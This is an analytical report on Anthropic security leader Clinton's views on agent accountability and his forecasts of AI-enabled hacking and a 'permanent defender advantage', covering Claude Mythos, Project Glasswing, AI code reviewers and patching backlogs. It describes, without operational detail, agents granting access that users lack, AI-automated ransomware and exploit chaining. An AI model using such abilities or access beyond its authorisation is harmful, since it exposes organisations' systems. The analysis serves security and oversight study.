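Other parts of the guide suggest that narrow accounts are a stopgap. Clinton advises companies to practise on low-risk agents so that they are ready when "high-autonomy use cases arrive", and says that agents doing multi-day work need to be governed "the way you govern people". In May he had said that some suppliers of login systems were only starting to look at identities for agents. He does not mention the Las Vegas argument in the guide, so how it fits with his new advice has to be inferred. Most likely, he still expects agents to need broad access, but prefers narrow accounts wherever they are sufficient until better controls exist.

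### Who is responsible?

Clinton is now clear that when an agent uses an employee's login, the employee is accountable for what it does, as for anything else done with those credentials. For such agents, this answers the question he raised in 2025. At Anthropic's webinar he said an employee who used an agent to hack internal systems would face "serious consequences".

This works best when the employee is at the keyboard. Cowork can also run scheduled tasks, and it increasingly runs in the cloud. An agent that works overnight through someone's login is in the middle position that Clinton warns about, even though he places Cowork at the other end. Microsoft, however, supports both agents that act with a user's permissions and agents that have their own, and it recommends using the user's permissions where the user's consent or personal data is involved.

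The answer is less complete for agents with their own accounts. When several engineers have shaped a change that Claude writes, Anthropic records Claude as the author and requires a human to review the code. Clinton does not say who answers for a bad change that the reviewer misses, and he had guessed in Las Vegas that human code review was only about 25% effective. He does say that accepting a risk is a decision for people with the authority to make it, which suggests that whoever approved the agent should answer for it.

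A shared agent can also give people access they don't have themselves. In Claude Tag, permissions belong to the channel, so someone without access to a set of code can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow. Anthropic plans an optional check that the person asking has permission too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly advises that a valid login does not establish which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify whom an agent is acting for.

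If the agent in Clinton's 2025 example had hacked the testing system through a programmer's login, the 2026 rules would make that programmer responsible. If it had its own account, the person responsible could still be whoever set the task, whoever approved the agent or the reviewer. Other companies have not settled this either. In November 2026, Microsoft still listed "who owns each agent" among the questions facing its customers.

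## Attackers, defenders and the forecast of a lasting defender advantage

Besides his advice on the agents that companies choose to run, Clinton has made a series of forecasts about outside attackers, who can use the same AI models to find flaws in other people's software. The early forecasts were mostly warnings, but by June 2026 he was predicting that defenders would gain a lasting advantage after a dangerous period.

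### Warnings, 2023 to 2025

Clinton told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he worried attackers would find security flaws far more easily than before. He expected that "a year, maybe two years from now" companies would stop planning around Patch Tuesday, Microsoft's monthly release of security fixes, and that "everybody's doing patches every day" would be the new normal. He was forecasting a change between late 2024 and late 2025.

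Daily patching was not normal by then. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) still described fixing flaws as slow manual work, with teams filing tickets and patching systems one at a time while trying not to disrupt the business. The pressure Clinton had foreseen arrived some months late. Another Fortune (2026) article that month estimated that defenders had a few hours to apply a fix, down from days.

On 29 April 2025, Clinton joined Matt Knight of OpenAI and Sandra Joyce of Google Threat Intelligence on a panel at the RSA Conference, a large annual security event. The session, *Shaping the Future of AI Security Through Collaboration* (Jaffer, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), covered how AI could help fight attackers and protect infrastructure. According to an apparently machine-written summary, the speakers agreed that defenders had an advantage at the time but were losing it fast. The summary does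 not quote Clinton, so it is poor evidence of what he thought.

The transcript of the Las Vegas talk that September is much better evidence. Clinton warned that AI was removing the skill gap between kinds of attackers. He asked the audience to imagine a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's tools, spending $100 on an AI service to carry out an attack as complex as the 2021 Colonial Pipeline hack, which shut down a major American fuel pipeline.

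Clinton took his real cases from a report Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier. North Koreans had used AI models in schemes to get hired as remote IT workers, and an attacker whom he called state-associated had automated a ransomware attack from start to finish. Neither case quite fits the amateur in his example. Clinton pointed out that Anthropic sees only the attackers who use its service. He concluded that companies would need automated defence for every part of their systems that an attacker could reach.

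### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in April 2026. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* explains that the model might find five flaws in one program and chain them into a single attack. Anthropic kept the model out of general release and gave it to about 50 organisations, which used it to check their own code under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June.

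Clinton has described these abilities as an unintended result of training the model to program better. If that is right, any company that builds a strong programming model will also have a strong hacking model, and Clinton expects every major model to develop the same abilities.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and it reported 6,202 serious flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% of those checked were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

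### The June 2026 keynote

Clinton spoke at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco on 24 June 2026. In the abstract for his talk, he wrote that the world was two to five years from the point where "software stops shipping security bugs". He predicted that by then every software maker would run a Mythos-class model in the automated system that tests and releases its code. He called this the "permanent defender advantage".

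The forecast depends on defenders checking code before attackers can see it. Today a maker releases a program with unknown flaws, and attackers and defenders race to find them. If a strong model checks each change before release, the maker can remove the flaws that an attacker with a similar model would have found. One repair also protects every user of the program. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, agreed that defenders would probably win in the long run because fixing bugs scales better than exploiting them.

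The forecast is weakest on completeness, because a software maker has to find every usable flaw, whereas an attacker needs only one, or a few that chain together. Longer searches also find more flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* lists computing power as an advantage for adversaries because it improves results on complex cyber tasks. A rich state could therefore search a popular program harder than the small team that wrote it. Clinton answers that checking will become cheap. In a later article, he advised security teams to ask what they would run "if scanning were nearly free".

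Clinton also wrote that the whole thesis depended on the model's weights alone, and that if they leaked "the advantage inverts overnight". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the forecast. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026), a report on the keynote, describes Clinton's warning that open-weight models could have advanced hacking abilities within 7 to 10 months. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) had predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Attackers would then have a comparable model whether or not anyone stole Claude's weights.

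Secrecy matters most until software makers check everything before release, because a leak would give attackers the model while old software is still full of unrepaired flaws. Once makers do check everything, the defenders' advantage should survive even if both sides have the same model. If defenders always need a better model than attackers have, the advantage is not permanent in any useful sense, because they have to win it again with every generation of models.

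### Do the dates fit together?

A social media post quotes Clinton as saying that about 18 very hard months would follow the arrival of such open-weight models. The remark may come from a conference held by Rubrik, a data-security company, on 9 June 2026. *One Frontier* (Gupta and Clinton, 2026) was a 15-minute session there on how companies can withstand attacks as models like Claude Mythos develop. Only the date and the subject connect the remark to that session, so the 18-month figure is much less reliably sourced than the dates from the keynote.

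The Converge Digest report also describes the 7 to 10 months both as the time until open-weight models gain these abilities and as their current lag behind the best closed models. If the figure is a lag, the count should start no later than April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, rather than at the June keynote. The table includes both readings.

| Forecast | Falls due | Position in December 2026 |
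|---|---|---|
| Daily patching replaces monthly patching | Late 2024 to late 2025 | Missed |
| Open-weight models reach Mythos's level, counted from April 2026 | Early November 2026 to early February 2027 | Window open |
| The same, counted from the keynote | Late January to late April 2027 | Window not yet open |
| About 18 very hard months end (unconfirmed remark) | May to October 2028 | Not due |
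| New software stops shipping security bugs | June 2028 to June 2031 | Not due |

The forecast dates match if the defender advantage arrives early, because the hard period would then end in the middle or autumn of 2028, just as makers stopped releasing flawed software. If the advantage takes the full five years, the forecasts leave a gap of more than two and a half years. Defence might get easier before 2031 because makers will have repaired most of the worst old flaws, but Clinton gave a different reason in the abstract.

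Others expected open-weight models to catch up sooner. In April, Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told Platformer that this would take "something like six months", which would have been October. In December 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the leading closed ones in general ability, but that is weak evidence about their hacking ability. A fairer test of Clinton's forecast is whether an open-weight model can complete the UK AI Security Institute's two simulated attacks, which Mythos Preview was the first model to finish.

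### Code review at Anthropic

Anthropic is already trying the idea by using its own models to check its code before release. In Las Vegas, Clinton guessed that human code review is about 25% effective, based on his 25 years in the industry, but he did not cite a measurement. He said that most people see a complicated change and click approve, even though many companies treat code review as the best protection against a rogue programmer. He argued that a model that was 50% effective would therefore be an obvious gain.

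In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (2026), Clinton describes several AI reviewers that each look for one kind of problem in a proposed change. Anthropic uses several so that they don't all share the same blind spots and one can catch another's mistake. Each has to write a proof that its finding is valid. The share of changes that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Anthropic also found that the new automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website.

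The first figure shows that reviewers now comment on many more changes, but not how many bugs they find or miss, because a comment may concern style or speed, and some comments are wrong. Clinton does not give dates for the two percentages. The code itself may also have changed, since Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025.

The figure of a third is closer to what Clinton was guessing at, because it is based on real bugs that had passed earlier checks. If people catch 25% of bugs, as he guessed, and the incident bugs are typical of those that people miss, automated checks would catch a third of the remaining 75%, or another 25%, for a total of 50%. But Anthropic now reserves human review for regulated or critical code, so for much of its code the automated checks replace human review instead of adding to it.

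The AI reviewers can look up past incidents while they work. If they had access to notes on the same incidents when Anthropic tested them, the results overstate how well they will do on new bugs. Also, not every incident is a security failure. The figures support Clinton's modest claim that models can add to human review, but the reviewers missed two thirds of such bugs, so they are far from making it possible to ship software with none.

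Clinton cites results from other companies, including Intercom, which makes customer-service software and automatically approves 19% of its code changes. Its releases doubled while downtime caused by faulty changes fell by 35%. This suggests that automated approval need not make software less reliable, though software that runs without interruption can still have security holes.

In September 2025 Clinton thought Claude was writing "somewhere 80 to 90%" of Anthropic's code, and in the 2026 article the figure is "about 80%" of merged code. The first figure was a spoken estimate and may include experiments and scripts that staff throw away, whereas merged code is only what the company accepts into its shared codebase. The figures don't establish a decline, but there is no sign yet of the rise to 98% that Clinton thought possible by early 2027.

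### Flaws and fixes in 2026

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding such flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

The reports have improved too. In May Anthropic still described a flood of poor AI-written reports reaching the people who maintain open-source projects. By October it wrote that maintainers were receiving high-quality ones. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, since it sends such reports itself.

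Large software makers have kept up best. By May, according to Anthropic, the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Microsoft expected the number of its new patches to keep growing for some time. This somewhat supports Clinton's long-term forecast, since a maker with staff and money can turn AI findings into fixes. It also leaves customers with more updates to install.

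Open-source projects have struggled to keep up with fixes because volunteers maintain many of them. By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, its count probably missed some fixes, and the security system was already overloaded. It expected many more patches soon.

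The 90 days for those 530 flaws had run out by late August. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had uncovered many flaws, but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

Checking the findings takes people too. By October Anthropic had more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source code and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It then launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends projects that sign up reports that no human has checked. This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Rubrik had a similar problem with its own code. After a month of scanning with Mythos Preview, it rebuilt its review process instead of hiring more reviewers, according to SiliconANGLE's *A month with Anthropic’s Mythos left Rubrik rethinking remediation* (2026).

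Automated repair might close the gap. Kollender, whose clients were "panicking" about Mythos, told Fortune in April that AI systems would probably come to rank, fix and test flaws themselves. She expected that, for at least the next year, defenders would be in a race they were not equipped to win. The evidence up to October fits her forecast and the difficult period that Clinton predicted. His forecast of a permanent defender advantage cannot be tested yet, because it concerns what makers will release from 2028 onward.

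### Old systems that nobody patches

Clinton's forecast is about new software, but much of the danger is in software already installed. The controllers that run power grids and water plants stay in use for decades. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that operators often cannot take these controllers offline to install a fix, so known flaws can remain unpatched for years. The Cloud Security Alliance makes the general point that fixing the code does not by itself fix the problem. A patch does not protect a machine that never receives it, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was.

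There are two good replies. First, companies can protect an old system without patching it by using safer default settings, requiring a second check at login, and keeping logs to detect intruders. Anthropic recommended all three in May because none depends on a particular fix arriving in time. Second, AI makes old systems easier to replace. Clinton writes that Claude now takes days to make changes across tens of thousands of lines of code that once took several quarters of negotiation between departments.

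The second reply works for a company that owns its code and can restart its servers, but it helps a water utility that relies on a supplier's sealed controller much less. Anthropic concedes that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". So even if Clinton is right about new software, attackers could keep an advantage against old equipment well into the 2030s.

### Who gains from the forecast?

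Anthropic sells models that find security flaws, and Clinton's forecast implies that every software maker will need one. His warning about leaks is also an argument for closed models over free ones. Platformer noted that critics have often treated AI companies' warnings about their own products as marketing. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Schneier (2026) objected to the quality of the evidence. He found it odd that almost none of the flaws had been patched and complained that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect said "trust us".

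Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. Much of the evidence that Mythos can find real flaws comes from outside the company, including the UK institute's tests and the security firms' checks. Some other sources, such as Mozilla and Rubrik, had early access to the model, so they are less independent. Anthropic has replied that it never advocated a ban on open models and regards those without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

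These replies answer the charge that the danger is invented, but they give less support to the claim that defenders need Anthropic's most restricted model in particular. Anthropic says that many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. In the three weeks after it released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The companies were repairing their own code and had staff to do the work, which seems to have mattered more than having the strongest model.
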